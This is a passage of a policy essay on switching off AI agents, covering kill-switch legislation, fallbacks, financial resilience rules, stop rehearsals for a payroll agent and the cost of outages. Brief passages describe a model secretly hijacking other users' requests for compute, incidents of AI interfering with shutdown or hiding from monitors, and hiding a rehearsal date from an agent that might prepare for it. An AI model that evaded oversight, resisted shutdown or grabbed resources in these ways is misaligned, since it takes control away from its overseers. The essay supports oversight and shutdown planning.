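According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the act would establish a graduated response framework, from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown. The bill itself is weaker. It would require companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. A separate paragraph lists the fuller set of graduated measures among the matters that the Secretary of Homeland Security "shall consider" when writing the detailed rules. These measures include slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, and moving dependent operations to "a backup system or an earlier version".

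The Secretary could consider all of this without requiring any of it, and then no company would have to keep a backup. Going back to an earlier version may also fail when both versions have the same fault, so O'Brien and colleagues include withdrawing previous versions among a developer's options.

Under the same paragraph, the Secretary must consider the risk that a measure "could disrupt critical infrastructure" when writing the rules. The bill does not repeat this duty for emergency orders, which the Secretary may issue after determining that a covered incident has occurred. Covered incidents include unintended behavior that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage. They also include interference with a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, and loss of control, so the Secretary could act before anyone was hurt.

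An emergency order has to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". Under this standard, the Secretary must weigh the harm from the AI system, but not necessarily the harm from an outage. A sensible Secretary would weigh both. The bill requires consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but it does not require the government to ask which hospitals or employers would lose a service.

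Those organizations would also get little warning. The developer has to tell users about the order and how it might affect them, as far as practicable, but the bill sets no minimum notice. A developer can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the Secretary then has five days to decide, but the order stays in force meanwhile. Defying it could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill gives the developer's customers no similar right. An employer that learned of an order on a Thursday afternoon could not count on a delay until after payday.

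As of late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists 12 cosponsors, two of them Republicans, and no recorded votes. Rep. Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. Otherwise, it will lapse in January and have to be reintroduced. Even if it passes, the current version would not affect open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves, according to Lieu's office. It also excludes incidents during structured testing, which is how OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face began.

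California's legislature had passed a similar clause two years earlier in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, according to the Longterm Wiki. The bill's text, listed in AGORA's database of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have required developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of training and of every copy of the model they controlled. In doing so, they would have had to "take into account, as appropriate," the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

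SB 1047 put this duty on the developer at the moment of shutdown, while the federal bill puts it on a government official beforehand. The federal timing seems better, because an official who finds that a shutdown would disable a hospital can still require the hospital or the developer to arrange a backup. A developer that discovers this during an emergency can only choose between the harm of shutting the model down and the harm of leaving it running. SB 1047 had no list of milder measures and did not mention backups, and the phrase "as appropriate" gave a reluctant developer plenty of room to delay. But it did require developers to describe in advance the conditions for shutting a model down, which would have made an improvised excuse easier to spot.

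### Whose losses count

The formula gives the right answer for society only if whoever uses it counts everyone's losses. If the payroll firm bears a quarter of the harm from an unsafe agent, and employees and their banks bear the rest, the firm's own threshold for stopping the agent rises from 62.5% to 87%. If the agent is 75% likely to be unsafe, the firm saves money by waiting, even though an immediate stop would cost less for everyone combined. This can happen even if the firm isn't callous, since it may have no record of losses in other people's bank accounts.

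An outage can hurt outsiders too, and a firm that doesn't bear their losses will be readier to stop its agent. If the firm bore only a quarter of both the harm and the outage cost, the two effects would cancel out and its threshold would return to 62.5%. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI developers might pool some of the losses from withdrawing a model, as shipowners do through mutual insurance. That would make developers readier to stop, but it would also give them less reason to make stopping cheaper, because the pool would pay for much of the outage. Making a firm liable for all the harm its agent does corrects the threshold without this drawback, provided the victims can trace the harm to the agent.

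Even a firm that wants to count everyone's losses may misjudge them. Everyone can see a missed payday and who ordered the shutdown that caused it. Harm from a faulty agent is uncertain when the decision is made, may take months to surface, and is easier to blame on something else. The manager who estimates p and h is often the one who would have to explain the outage, and so has a motive to guess low. The International AI Safety Report, in a passage quoted in a California State Assembly analysis, describes a wider dilemma in which acting early on limited evidence may turn out to be unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may make the damage impossible to prevent.

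Waiting also tends to last longer than anyone intended. In the original example, a firm that thinks its agent is 50% likely to be unsafe should wait for a one-day inquiry, because the threshold for stopping the agent is 62.5%. If the firm expected the inquiry to take three days, the threshold would be only 36% and it should stop the agent immediately. But suppose each day ends without an answer and with a promise of one by tomorrow. The firm then faces the same one-day choice each evening and keeps waiting, until it has waited the three days it would have rejected at the start. The firm could prevent this by setting a deadline before the inquiry began and agreeing to stop the agent when it expired. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing training works this way.

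A more troubling objection is that sparing critical systems gives vendors a reason to make their systems critical. If an agent becomes more disruptive to stop but no more dangerous, stopping it requires stronger evidence, so a vendor can protect its product from being switched off by making it harder to replace. The OpenAI paper raises a concern about where this could lead, comparing an agent with no workable fallback to the banking system or the electric grid, which nobody can shut down without major disruption.

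The exception can also leave essential users relying on a dangerous system. In another scenario from *Deployment corrections*, a model secretly hijacks other users' requests to get more computing power for its own task, and at first about 15% of requests receive irrelevant answers. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except a short list of essential users, who keep getting wrong answers until the developer's security staff finish their analysis at 5 a.m. and shut the model down completely. An emergency service might be better off with no answers than with one in seven wrong, because its staff would then know to do the work themselves.

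A regulator can reduce the reward for becoming critical by attaching a condition to the exception. An operator that asked for a slower shutdown because its service was critical could have to show a tested fallback, or accept a date by which it would have one. It would get more time but would still have to prepare for a shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues similarly want developers' contracts to require fallbacks, especially from customers in critical infrastructure. They also note that in some areas, such as nuclear launch decisions, it may be safer to limit AI's role in the first place.

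## The view that dependence can be engineered away

Reliability engineers, who keep large computer services running, and financial regulators, who plan for bank failures, both assume that any part of a system will eventually stop working. They treat a business's inability to cope when that happens as a design fault with known remedies. On this view, the payroll manager faces a dilemma at 1 p.m. on Thursday because nobody had built another way to send the file months earlier.

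On this view, firms don't have to use less AI. An agent can do nearly all of a firm's payroll, for example, as long as the firm spends part of the savings on staying able to run payroll without it for a while.

### How Google took down its own service

Chubby is a lock service inside Google, which programs use to agree on which of them may change a shared file or take charge of a task. Google placed copies of the global version in different regions so that a local failure would not stop it. It failed so rarely that other teams built services that could not work without it. When it did fail, those services failed too, and many of the outages affected Google's users. *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering*, attributes the problem to Chubby's high reliability, which gave teams a false sense of security.

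The engineers responded by making Chubby less reliable. They had set a service level objective for it, a target for how much of the time it should be available. If a quarter passes without real failures pushing Chubby below that target, they take it down on purpose. The book gives a target of 99.95% for another Google service, Compute Engine, which would allow about 65 minutes of downtime in a 90-day quarter. If real failures had used only five of those minutes, engineers following the Chubby policy could switch the service off for about another hour and still meet the target. A team that has wrongly assumed Chubby will always be available finds out soon afterward, while the mistake is still easy to correct.

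Google runs a similar exercise on a set of test servers, as Ross and Rensin explain in *SLOs, SLIs, SLAs, oh my* (2017). The servers were meant only for experiments, and could be down for 48 hours before the support team had to look at them. But some of the experiments became critical services, and a few hours of downtime caused widespread alarm. Now the servers' owners send out a warning every quarter, then block every service except those on a short list. The block lasts several hours, but they can quickly reverse it if it causes a major problem. They then get a list of the services that should not have been using the servers, and help the teams responsible move those services elsewhere.

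Neither account gives figures for the outages Google avoided, but the company evidently thought the practice worth keeping, since Google Cloud was still recommending planned downtime to its customers in 2021. A firm could copy the practice by promising staff that the payroll agent will be available for only 12 of the 13 weekly pay runs in a quarter, so they would have to plan to do the other one without it.

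However, a service that keeps working through an hour without Chubby might still fail if the outage lasted a week. Google's engineers also trust Chubby and can switch it back on if the exercise goes badly, but an organization that stops a suspect agent may have to leave it off until an inquiry ends.

### Building a fallback

The cheapest remedy is a written fallback procedure that a first-time user can follow. For payroll, it would name the person who can declare the agent out of service, and a deputy. It would also give the location of a recent copy of the staff list, hours and bank details that the agent cannot alter, since the agent's own records may be unreliable. The clerks would start from last week's payments, correct them for employees whose pay has changed, get the manager's approval and upload the file to the bank with their own logins. They would fix any remaining errors in the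 next pay run.

The procedure also needs people who can carry it out. Suppose a firm has 500 employees and a clerk needs ten minutes to calculate each one's pay by hand. Two clerks would need almost 42 hours, but they have only four between 1 p.m. and the bank's deadline. If only 40 employees' pay has changed since last week, the clerks can recalculate those 40 in three hours and 20 minutes and repeat last week's payments for everyone else. Some people may then receive slightly the wrong amount.

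To stay in practice, the clerks could calculate the pay of 25 randomly chosen employees each week without the agent's help. This takes a little over four hours of work, and comparing the results with the agent's can also catch its mistakes. The practice maintains the clerks' skill, but the firm would still have too few of them to do the whole payroll by hand.

A second supplier can provide that capacity if the firm keeps the supplier ready. The firm has to sign the contract, complete the security checks and get the bank's approval in advance. It then sends the supplier the same staff data every week, and the supplier prepares a payment file but doesn't send it unless the firm gives permission in an emergency. Comparing this file with the agent's each week would also have exposed the two altered account numbers in the payroll example, provided the second supplier got its data directly from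 the firm's records rather than from the agent. Approval can be the slowest step, which is one reason the Pentagon's reliance on a single AI model in its classified systems became a problem in 2026.

To replace only the AI model, the firm needs a relay between the agent and the model. The agent sends each request to the relay in a standard form, and the relay translates it for whichever model is in use. Switching models then means changing a setting. Engineers also regularly test the backup model on past cases with known answers, because a model that accepts the same requests may still give worse answers. Gartner's *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI* suggests an open-source model on the firm's own servers as one possible fallback. No vendor can switch it off, though it may be less capable than the model it replaces.

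With a relay, the agent can safely use only the features that both models offer. A relay is easier to include at the start than to add later, when engineers need the slower techniques for retiring old systems.

### What financial regulators require

British regulators have made a version of this planning compulsory for banks, insurers and some other financial firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) wrote the rules with the Bank of England and its banking supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority. The rules took effect on 31 March 2022, and firms had until 31 March 2025 to comply. Each firm has to identify its important business services, those whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to consumers or markets. For each service, it sets an impact tolerance, the maximum tolerable disruption. The firm then maps what each service relies on, tests whether it can stay within the tolerance,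 and fixes the weaknesses it finds.

Suppose a bank decides that its customers can go without sending payments for at most eight hours, and an AI agent handles those payments. If the bank can move the work to a fallback in six hours, it can stop the agent at any time and stay within its tolerance. If the move takes 20 hours, the bank has found a vulnerability, and the rules require it to address the problem before any emergency. The same tolerance applies whatever causes the disruption, so preparations for a cyberattack or a power failure would also help if the bank chose to switch off the agent.

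However, an impact tolerance limits only how long the service can be down, so a bank could stay within it by never switching off a suspect agent. The bank would also need to limit revocation latency, or how long a suspect agent can keep working, and its tests would have to include deliberately stopping the agent.

The EU's rules deal more directly with leaving a supplier. *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), usually called the Digital Operational Resilience Act or DORA, covers financial firms and their technology suppliers. It requires firms to have an exit strategy for any technology service that supports a critical or important function. The strategy must allow for the supplier's failure, a decline in the quality of its service, and the end of the contract, according to the text in myctrl.tools' *Article 28.8*. The copy of the law on Springlex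 (2022) includes evidence of weaknesses in how the supplier protects data among the grounds for ending a contract. A bank that had such evidence about an agent's vendor would therefore have the right to leave, and would already have been required to plan its exit.

Under Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026), a firm writes a separate plan for each contract that supports a critical function, logs every test and keeps instructions for carrying out the exit. The exit must not disrupt the business, put the firm in breach of its regulatory duties or reduce the quality of its service. This standard is demanding, but it suits an orderly departure over weeks or months. A payroll manager with four hours to act would still need a faster fallback until the exit was complete.

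Resolution plans were a response to the financial crisis of 2008, when governments rescued banks they considered too big to fail. Letting a large bank collapse would have stopped payments and cut people off from their deposits, so the government's power to let it fail was nominal, like an off switch that nobody dares to use. A resolution plan separates the bank from the functions the public needs. Before any crisis, the bank and its regulators identify those functions, decide who could run them if the bank failed, and arrange for the staff and computer systems behind them to keep working. They also decide which shareholders and creditors will bear the losses. A credible plan reduces the protection a bank gets from being indispensable.

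The same approach would address the worry that AI vendors will make their agents hard to replace to protect them from being switched off. But officials may not use a plan even when they have one. Swiss authorities had a resolution plan for Credit Suisse, yet when the bank was failing in March 2023, they arranged a takeover by its rival UBS, with government guarantees, because they judged that carrying out the plan would be riskier. People deciding whether to switch off an important agent may well make the same judgment about a fallback that nobody has used.

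### Regulators on AI agents

For years the Bank of England held that existing rules were enough to manage the risks of AI. In March 2026 its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, asked for further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). Three months later Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden went further, saying in a speech that the Bank's frameworks were "not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a human could not realistically check everything an agent does, according to Reuters (Seers, 2026).

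Breeden said the Bank was considering "enhanced recovery", which would let one bank take over another's basic functions during a disruption. This would apply the idea of a second supplier to a whole bank. The Bank was also considering kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. By the end of September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, 2026). Enhanced recovery would complement a kill switch, because officials will find it easier to use the switch if customers can still make payments afterwards.

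The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, consulted in June 2026 on how financial firms should adopt AI. According to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, it warned that agents could stray from a firm's intentions without staff being able to intervene quickly, and proposed human approval for high-risk actions. It also proposed that firms include AI scenarios in their tests and exercises and manage the risk of relying on a few AI suppliers, including the risk to business continuity, according to Regulation Tomorrow. The board released its report in October with 12 non-binding "sound practices" (Lai, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*, 2026).

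Much of the regulators' other work in 2026 treated AI as a tool for attackers. A May statement from the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury told firms to be able to recover quickly from disruption, but it was about cyberattacks by people using advanced models. The Bank's 2027 stress test will also cover threats from advanced AI, focusing on sophisticated cyber incidents, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). Both should improve fallbacks in general, but a bank could do well on both without ever having switched off one of its own agents.

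### A stop rehearsal for the payroll agent

In a stop rehearsal, an organization switches off a working agent as a planned exercise and carries on without it. The design here applies Google's method to the payroll agent, and its pass marks are illustrative.

Someone outside the payroll department, such as the head of internal audit, leads the rehearsal and can call it off. An administrator revokes the agent's access, two clerks build the payment file and the payroll manager approves it. The leader warns them a week ahead but keeps the date out of any mailbox or calendar that the agent can read. An agent that knew the date could prepare for it, and the rehearsal would then be a worse test of an unplanned stop.

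The first attempt should not put anyone's wages at risk. The clerks build a file using the fallback procedure while the agent works normally, and the leader compares it with the agent's. Once the clerks can do this reliably, the firm stops the agent for real on a Thursday, the day before payday.

At noon the leader of the rehearsal stores a copy of the agent's finished payment file, after a clerk who is not taking part has checked it. At 1 p.m. the leader announces that, for the rehearsal, the agent has changed two account numbers. The administrator revokes the agent's credentials, then tells it to edit a dummy record to confirm that it no longer can. The clerks follow the written procedure to prepare their own file without looking at the stored one. At 4:30 the leader compares the two files. The manager sends the clerks' file to the bank if it is good enough. Otherwise the manager sends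 the stored file, so that employees still get their wages on Friday even though the firm has failed the rehearsal.

The firm passes only if it meets every mark in the table.

| What the leader measures | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Time from the announcement to the agent's last successful action | 15 minutes or less |
| Time at which the clerks' file is ready | 4:30 p.m. or earlier |
| Employees left out or matched to a wrong account | None |
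| Largest underpayment, compared with the stored file | $50 |
| Help from the agent or its vendor | None |
| Duplicate payments after the agent restarts | None |

The last mark matters because the agent may still have Thursday's payments in its queue when it comes back online, and could pay everyone twice. The leader also lists anything else that stopped working, such as tax reports or pension contributions, and gives each problem an owner and a deadline. After a failure, the firm repeats the exercise within a month.

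A quarterly rehearsal would match Google's schedule. At least one of the clerks should be new to it each time, or the firm will learn only that two particular people can do the job. Once a year the agent should stay off for two consecutive pay runs, because errors from the shortcut carry over into the second week and may be harder to correct than the clerks expect.

Few firms test a shutdown process, so most managers have to guess what an outage would cost. A rehearsal lets them measure it. In the earlier example, having a fallback lowered the evidence threshold from 62.5% to 14%. Once the firm passed a rehearsal, it could make the lower threshold a rule. The manager who found the altered account numbers would then have permission to stop the agent on fairly weak evidence, knowing that employees would still get paid.

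### Costs and weak points

A fallback uses up some of the money the agent saves. Suppose the agent could replace six payroll clerks who cost $80,000 each, saving $480,000 a year. Keeping two of them costs $160,000, and four rehearsals might cost another $20,000, which together take more than a third of the saving. On the earlier figures, the fallback makes each stop $1.8 million less costly, so it pays for itself if the firm expects to stop the agent at least once in ten years. That is a reasonable bet for payroll, though a manager under pressure to cut costs this year may not take it.

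Full backup staffing is harder to justify for customer service. In the earlier example, keeping enough employees to answer every message without the agent would cancel the saving. But if only 60 of the 400 messages an hour are urgent, such as reports of stolen cards, the ten remaining employees can still help the customers who would suffer most, as long as the firm can identify those messages without the agent. The British rules encourage this kind of choice by making firms decide which services must keep running.

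Some agents work too fast or at too large a scale for people to replace them even partly. The organization's fallback is then to use another automated system or do less of the work.

Written exit plans can also give false confidence. In FinTech Global's *DORA compliance*, the firm Copla says many financial institutions think they have met their exit duties once a contract includes termination rights and a notice period. It warns that a service can be "perfectly legal to terminate and still be operationally immovable". British supervisors seem to share the concern. A-Team Insight's *PS26/2* describes new reporting rules, which will apply from March 2027, as a shift toward structured data on how services hold up under stress. But the data will come from real incidents, so a fallback that no one has needed yet could be useless without any report showing it.

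A second supplier may share the first one's flaw or be too busy to help. UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, points out that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms at once. They might all then turn to the same few alternatives, and a supplier that could easily take on one firm's payroll might not manage a thousand. Firms can pay to reserve capacity, which adds to the cost. Enhanced recovery has the same limitation, since one bank cannot take over another's payments if both have lost the same model.

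The British and EU rules also apply only to the financial sector. An ordinary employer with a payroll agent has no regulator asking about its impact tolerance, and may never practise shutting the agent off unless someone else demands it. Gartner expects clients and insurers to apply that pressure by increasingly asking what a company would do if its AI provider shut down or its model went rogue.

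## What an outage costs

The best evidence of what a manager risks by switching off an agent comes from systems that stopped without warning. The earlier examples assumed that a payroll outage would cost $2 million, and the higher that figure, the more evidence a manager needs to justify stopping a suspect agent. Real figures exist, but most come from surveys, trade bodies and consultants, and the largest outages did not involve AI.

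### Six weeks without Kronos

Thousands of US employers used Kronos, online services from Ultimate Kronos Group (UKG), to schedule shifts, record hours and calculate pay. Late on Saturday 11 December 2021, UKG noticed unusual activity that proved to be ransomware, software that locks data until the victim pays. UKG warned customers that repairs could take several weeks and told them to find other ways of working, according to H-ISAC (2021), a group that shares security warnings among health organizations. The outage affected about 8 million employees, according to Sullivan (2022), in *Hackers disrupt payroll for thousands of employers*. SHRM, an association of personnel managers, reported that UKG had restored its core services to every customer by 22 January, six weeks after the attack.

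The employers Sullivan describes kept paying wages, but many paid the wrong amounts. The city of Cleveland estimated pay from scheduled hours or repeated earlier paychecks. A hospital in Missoula, Montana, repeated an early December paycheck, so more than 250 nurses missed out on pay. UMass Memorial, a Massachusetts hospital group, had to run payroll on 16 December, five days after the attack, and used hours from a previous period, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It adjusted for new hires and departures, but a union still found errors in overtime and bonuses, HR Dive reports.

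The fallback procedure in the previous section also starts from the last pay run, but clerks then correct the pay of anyone whose hours have changed. Many Kronos customers could not do this promptly, because the system that recorded hours had failed. Their employees' pay differed more than usual from the previous period's, because they were working holidays and covering for colleagues sick with the omicron variant of the coronavirus.

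Franciscan Health, a group of 14 hospitals, built a manual system to pay people exactly what they had earned, which was harder than estimating their pay. This avoided most of the corrections, but the group still had to load a month of manual records when Kronos returned, according to SHRM. Other employers' estimates were sometimes too high, and *Workers overpaid during cyberattack told they have to pay employers back* (Dissent, 2022) relays a television station's report that employers were asking for the money back.

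The lawsuits give some idea of what the errors cost. A Michigan health system paid $325,000 to settle the claims of over 2,000 workers, or at most about $160 each (Wargo, 2024, *Mich. Health Co. Settles Payroll Outage Dispute For $325K*). Two Florida health systems, Ascension and Sacred Heart, agreed to a $19.7 million settlement that covered several wage disputes. SC Media reports that only $3.74 million of it was for the Kronos outage, on top of any wages the workers were owed. None of these sums includes the time staff spent on spreadsheets and corrections, which may well have cost most employers more than the lawsuits did.

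### Delayed money and lost money

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, carries claims and payments between US health providers and insurers. It handled 15 billion transactions a year before a cyberattack disrupted its services on 21 February 2024, according to the American Hospital Association. Between 9 and 12 March, the association surveyed hospitals about the effects and received nearly 1,000 responses. In the results, *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals’ Finances* (2024), 82% of hospitals reported an effect on cash flow, and nearly 60% of those put the effect on revenue at $1 million a day or more.

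These figures mix money that arrived late with money that never arrived. Suppose a hospital should receive $1 million a day, gets nothing for 30 days and then receives everything it is owed. Its shortfall peaks at $30 million, but borrowing to cover it at 8% a year costs only about $100,000. A hospital that cannot borrow may be unable to pay its staff.

The largest estimates of hospitals' losses from the Change Healthcare attack mostly measure delayed payments. The Florida Hospital Association put the effect on 106 hospitals' cash flow at $1.3 billion a month, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The financial losses for hospitals stemming from Change attack*, but its chief executive was describing payments that insurers had not yet made. Later payment would not undo all the harm, since 74% of hospitals in the American Hospital Association's (2024) national survey reported a direct effect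 on patient care. The association was also calling for help for its members when it released these results, so the hospitals' own estimates should be treated with some caution.

The outage at CDK Global is closer to cutting off a suspect agent, because CDK switched off its own systems. About 15,000 car dealers in North America ran their businesses on its software. On 19 June 2024, CDK discovered a breach and shut the systems down (Trudell, 2024, *Software company plans to pay tens of millions in ransom to hackers*). Most of the systems stayed down until 5 July, and some dealers went back to pen and paper (ArentFox Schiff, *CDK Cyberattack Expected to Cost Car Dealers More than $1 billion*).

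Anderson Economic Group, a Michigan consultancy, first forecast that dealers would lose $944 million if the disruption ran into a third week, according to FOX 29's *Car dealership losses from CDK software outage could soon reach $1 billion*. It then raised its estimate to $1.02 billion, using actual June car sales, the length of the outage and what publicly traded dealer groups had told investors. The total includes revenue from nearly 56,200 lost new-car sales, lost earnings on parts and service, extra staff and IT costs, and interest on cars that dealers could not sell. It leaves out harm to customers, damage to reputations and the cost of lawsuits, according to Proteus Cyber's *Study CDK cyberattack to cost dealerships over 1 billion in losses*. But some buyers waited a few weeks, as Quartz points out, so part of the loss was again a delay.

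Divided among 15,000 dealers, $1.02 billion is about $68,000 each over three weeks, or a little over $3,000 a day. AutoNation, a large chain, coped by using manual processes and expected no material effect on its overall financial condition, although some connected systems were not due back until the end of July, according to RICentral (2024). For a dealer deciding whether to stop its own agent, the relevant cost is therefore thousands of dollars a day. The billion-dollar total is relevant to a supplier such as CDK, or to a government that can order a widely used AI model to shut down, because their decisions stop thousands of businesses at once.

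CDK had stronger evidence for that decision than most managers will have, because it had already found the breach. It did not bear most of the losses that Anderson counted, but they still put it under pressure to restore service quickly. Trudell reported that CDK planned to pay a ransom of tens of millions of dollars, much less than its customers were losing. The customer-service firm in the earlier example feels similar pressure as its queue grows.

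### AI outages in 2026

So far, AI services have gone down often but briefly. Ookla, a company that tracks online services, counted the days on which user complaints about a service were more than ten times their usual level. The total for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, with Claude accounting for 39, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026). Claude had drawn almost no complaints in early 2025, so part of the increase is probably due to its growing number of users.

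Some disruptions have lasted most of a working day, according to the providers' own records. On 23 July 2026, some users of ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and OpenAI's API saw errors over six hours and 42 minutes. Failed network maintenance at a supplier caused the first errors, and the supplier's automatic defenses against attack then caused a second wave, according to OpenAI (2026). A week earlier, some requests to Claude had failed over nearly four hours, though Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) places most of the errors in the first hour.

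ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the morning of 3 September. Individual outages are common, but it was unusual for all three services to go down together, according to Walker (2026) in *Widespread AI outage underway*. Claude and Grok began to fail shortly before 9:30 a.m. Eastern time, and ChatGPT followed at 10:43. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' records and calculated that the three outages overlapped for 93 minutes.

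That figure is probably a maximum. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI said it fixed the routing error behind its first failures after 34 minutes, though it later recorded a second period of errors. A copy of OpenAI's record in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) shows the incident open for almost two hours, but some requests can succeed while an incident is open. Anthropic's updates, copied in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), show only two Claude models still had unusual error rates by 11:25. A firm whose agent could run on a different Claude model may therefore have been able to resume work almost an hour before Anthropic declared the outage over.

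Firms with a second supplier on standby had less protection that morning than they expected. Duke University's public log, Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), recorded problems with Claude too at 11:29, two hours after Anthropic's first notice. The outages may have been connected. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, blamed a failure at its computing center in Memphis and apologized to the "compute partners" affected, but Xinhua found no public confirmation that the three outages shared a cause. If two AI suppliers rent computers in the same building, one power failure can stop both.

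None of these records includes what the outages cost customers. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, reported that when Claude failed on 2 June, coding assistants and bots that sort customers' requests stopped working, as did some data processing, but it did not measure the losses.

Intercom (2026) describes an outage of Fin, its AI agent that answers customers' messages on behalf of other companies. On 14 April one table in Intercom's database reached the highest ID number it could assign and could not accept new records, and Fin stopped replying in the US region for about an hour. The unanswered messages stayed in an inbox where the companies' employees could deal with them. Engineers then used an emergency switch to get Fin replying again, but for the next 40 minutes it could not pass customers to a person when they asked for one. Some of those customers may have been worse off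 than customers during the full outage, whose messages at least went to staff.

A week later, a software release triggered a defect that had been dormant in Intercom's code for years, and Fin stopped answering some conversations for about 8% of Intercom's customers. The first fault lasted 12 minutes, but clearing the queue took another 44. After a longer fault that evening, stalled conversations resumed only when the customer wrote again or an administrator prompted Fin (Intercom, 2026). Counting only the minutes when Fin was down would have missed much of the disruption.

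The evidence is thinner for software work. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes an earlier study of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023. The study found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian programmers' output over a short period, and less experienced programmers even did better without ChatGPT. But programmers in 2023 mostly asked a chatbot for help, while many now hand whole tasks to agents. By February 2026, METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, was struggling to run an experiment on the subject because more developers were refusing to work without AI for it. Their reluctance suggests that an outage would cost more now, but it does not show how much more.

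### How the cost grows with time

As an outage goes on, its cost grows differently for each kind of agent. The table shows this for the earlier examples, using outages of different lengths. It is based on an eight-hour working day, a weekly pay run, customers who never give up waiting, and a 5% chance each working day that the firm will need to release an urgent software fix.

| Time without the agent | Pay runs missed, if the stop begins just after one | Customer messages unanswered | Chance that an urgent fix has been needed |
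|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0 | 320 | Under 1% |
| One working day | 0 | 2,560 | 5% |
| Five working days | 1 | 12,800 | 23% |
| Ten working days | 2 | 25,600 | 40% |

The disruption from a payroll outage grows in steps. Stopping a payroll agent is least disruptive just after the bank has accepted a payment file. If the agent also records working hours, as Kronos did, employees need to start keeping their own records immediately. Each further payday adds another round of errors, and the disruption grows again when tax forms fall due. Sullivan reported that the backlog from the Kronos outage could delay those forms in the worst cases, so the end of the year is a bad time for a long stop.

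In customer service, the harm to customers grows faster than the number of unanswered messages, because those who wrote first are still waiting. After two hours, the customers in the example have waited a combined 640 hours. After eight hours, they have waited 10,240 hours, 16 times as much. A stop does the least harm if it begins when no more messages are arriving than the staff can answer. The ten employees in the example can handle 80 an hour, so if only 60 an hour arrive on a Sunday evening, the firm could stop the agent then without creating a backlog, provided the employees are at work.

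Stopping a deployment agent causes little disruption until someone needs to release an urgent fix. During the second Fin outage on 21 April, Intercom's engineers released a fix that only partly worked, then a second one that resolved the problem. If their release system had been off, Fin would have stayed broken until they found another way to release the fix. The best time to stop such an agent is after the latest release has run long enough to reveal serious faults, when no security fix is waiting and engineers can restore the previous version without the agent. A firm that suspends releases over a holiday could stop the agent then with almost no disruption.

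Leaving a faulty release system running can do more harm than a delay. On 23 April 2026, a bug at GitHub, a service where programmers store and combine their code, caused some newly merged changes to undo earlier ones. The bug affected 2,092 proposed changes, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. If GitHub had stopped merging code, programmers would have had to wait, but they would not have had to find and restore missing work.

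The disruption from stopping an agent changes from hour to hour, and so does the amount of evidence a manager needs to justify it. Two altered account numbers might justify stopping the payroll agent on Friday morning, when the next pay run is six days away, but not at 4 p.m. on Thursday, the day of the run, if nobody else can build the payroll file.

### From accidents to planned stops

An unplanned outage may cost far more than a planned stop of the same length. Attackers can choose the worst moment, and a security executive told Sullivan that this made a payroll supplier an attractive target in the holiday season. An organization stopping its own agent can warn its customers, copy the records it will need and, if the danger allows, wait until a stop would cost less. Kronos customers could not prepare in this way, and many lost access to records of their employees' hours as well as the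 software. Revoking an agent's credentials, by contrast, normally leaves the organization's data in place.

Some of the costs above came from the attacks and would not follow from switching off an agent. Kronos customers faced claims over stolen personal data as well as unpaid wages, and CDK faced a ransom demand. A firm that stops only its own agent also does not have to compete with thousands of others for a replacement. An emergency order against a popular AI model would affect many businesses at once, as the CDK outage did, even if officials had planned it carefully.

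The same cases may understate the harm from a planned stop if the organization intends never to use the agent again. Employers could repeat old paychecks because they expected to find out what each person should have received once Kronos returned. Car buyers could wait because dealers expected to be selling normally within weeks. Outages at AI companies have mostly ended within a day, so they are even weaker evidence of how a firm would manage during a month-long investigation of a suspect agent.

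These organizations also still had people who could do at least some of the work. Franciscan's payroll, IT and personnel staff built its manual system, and car dealers knew how to write up a sale on paper. A hospital group that had dismissed its payroll staff after giving their work to an agent would have had to find replacements before it could start building a manual system, with the first payday perhaps five days away.

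## Whether people and procedures can take over

A firm that gives its payroll to an agent can lose the ability to do the work by hand. The clerks may have left, or they may still work there but be out of practice at calculating wages. The instructions may also be out of date because nobody revised them as the agent's work changed. These losses of skill, headcount and procedure often happen together, but fixing one doesn't fix the others. For example, newly hired clerks can't do much with instructions for a payroll system that the firm abandoned two years ago.

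### Skills that fade without use

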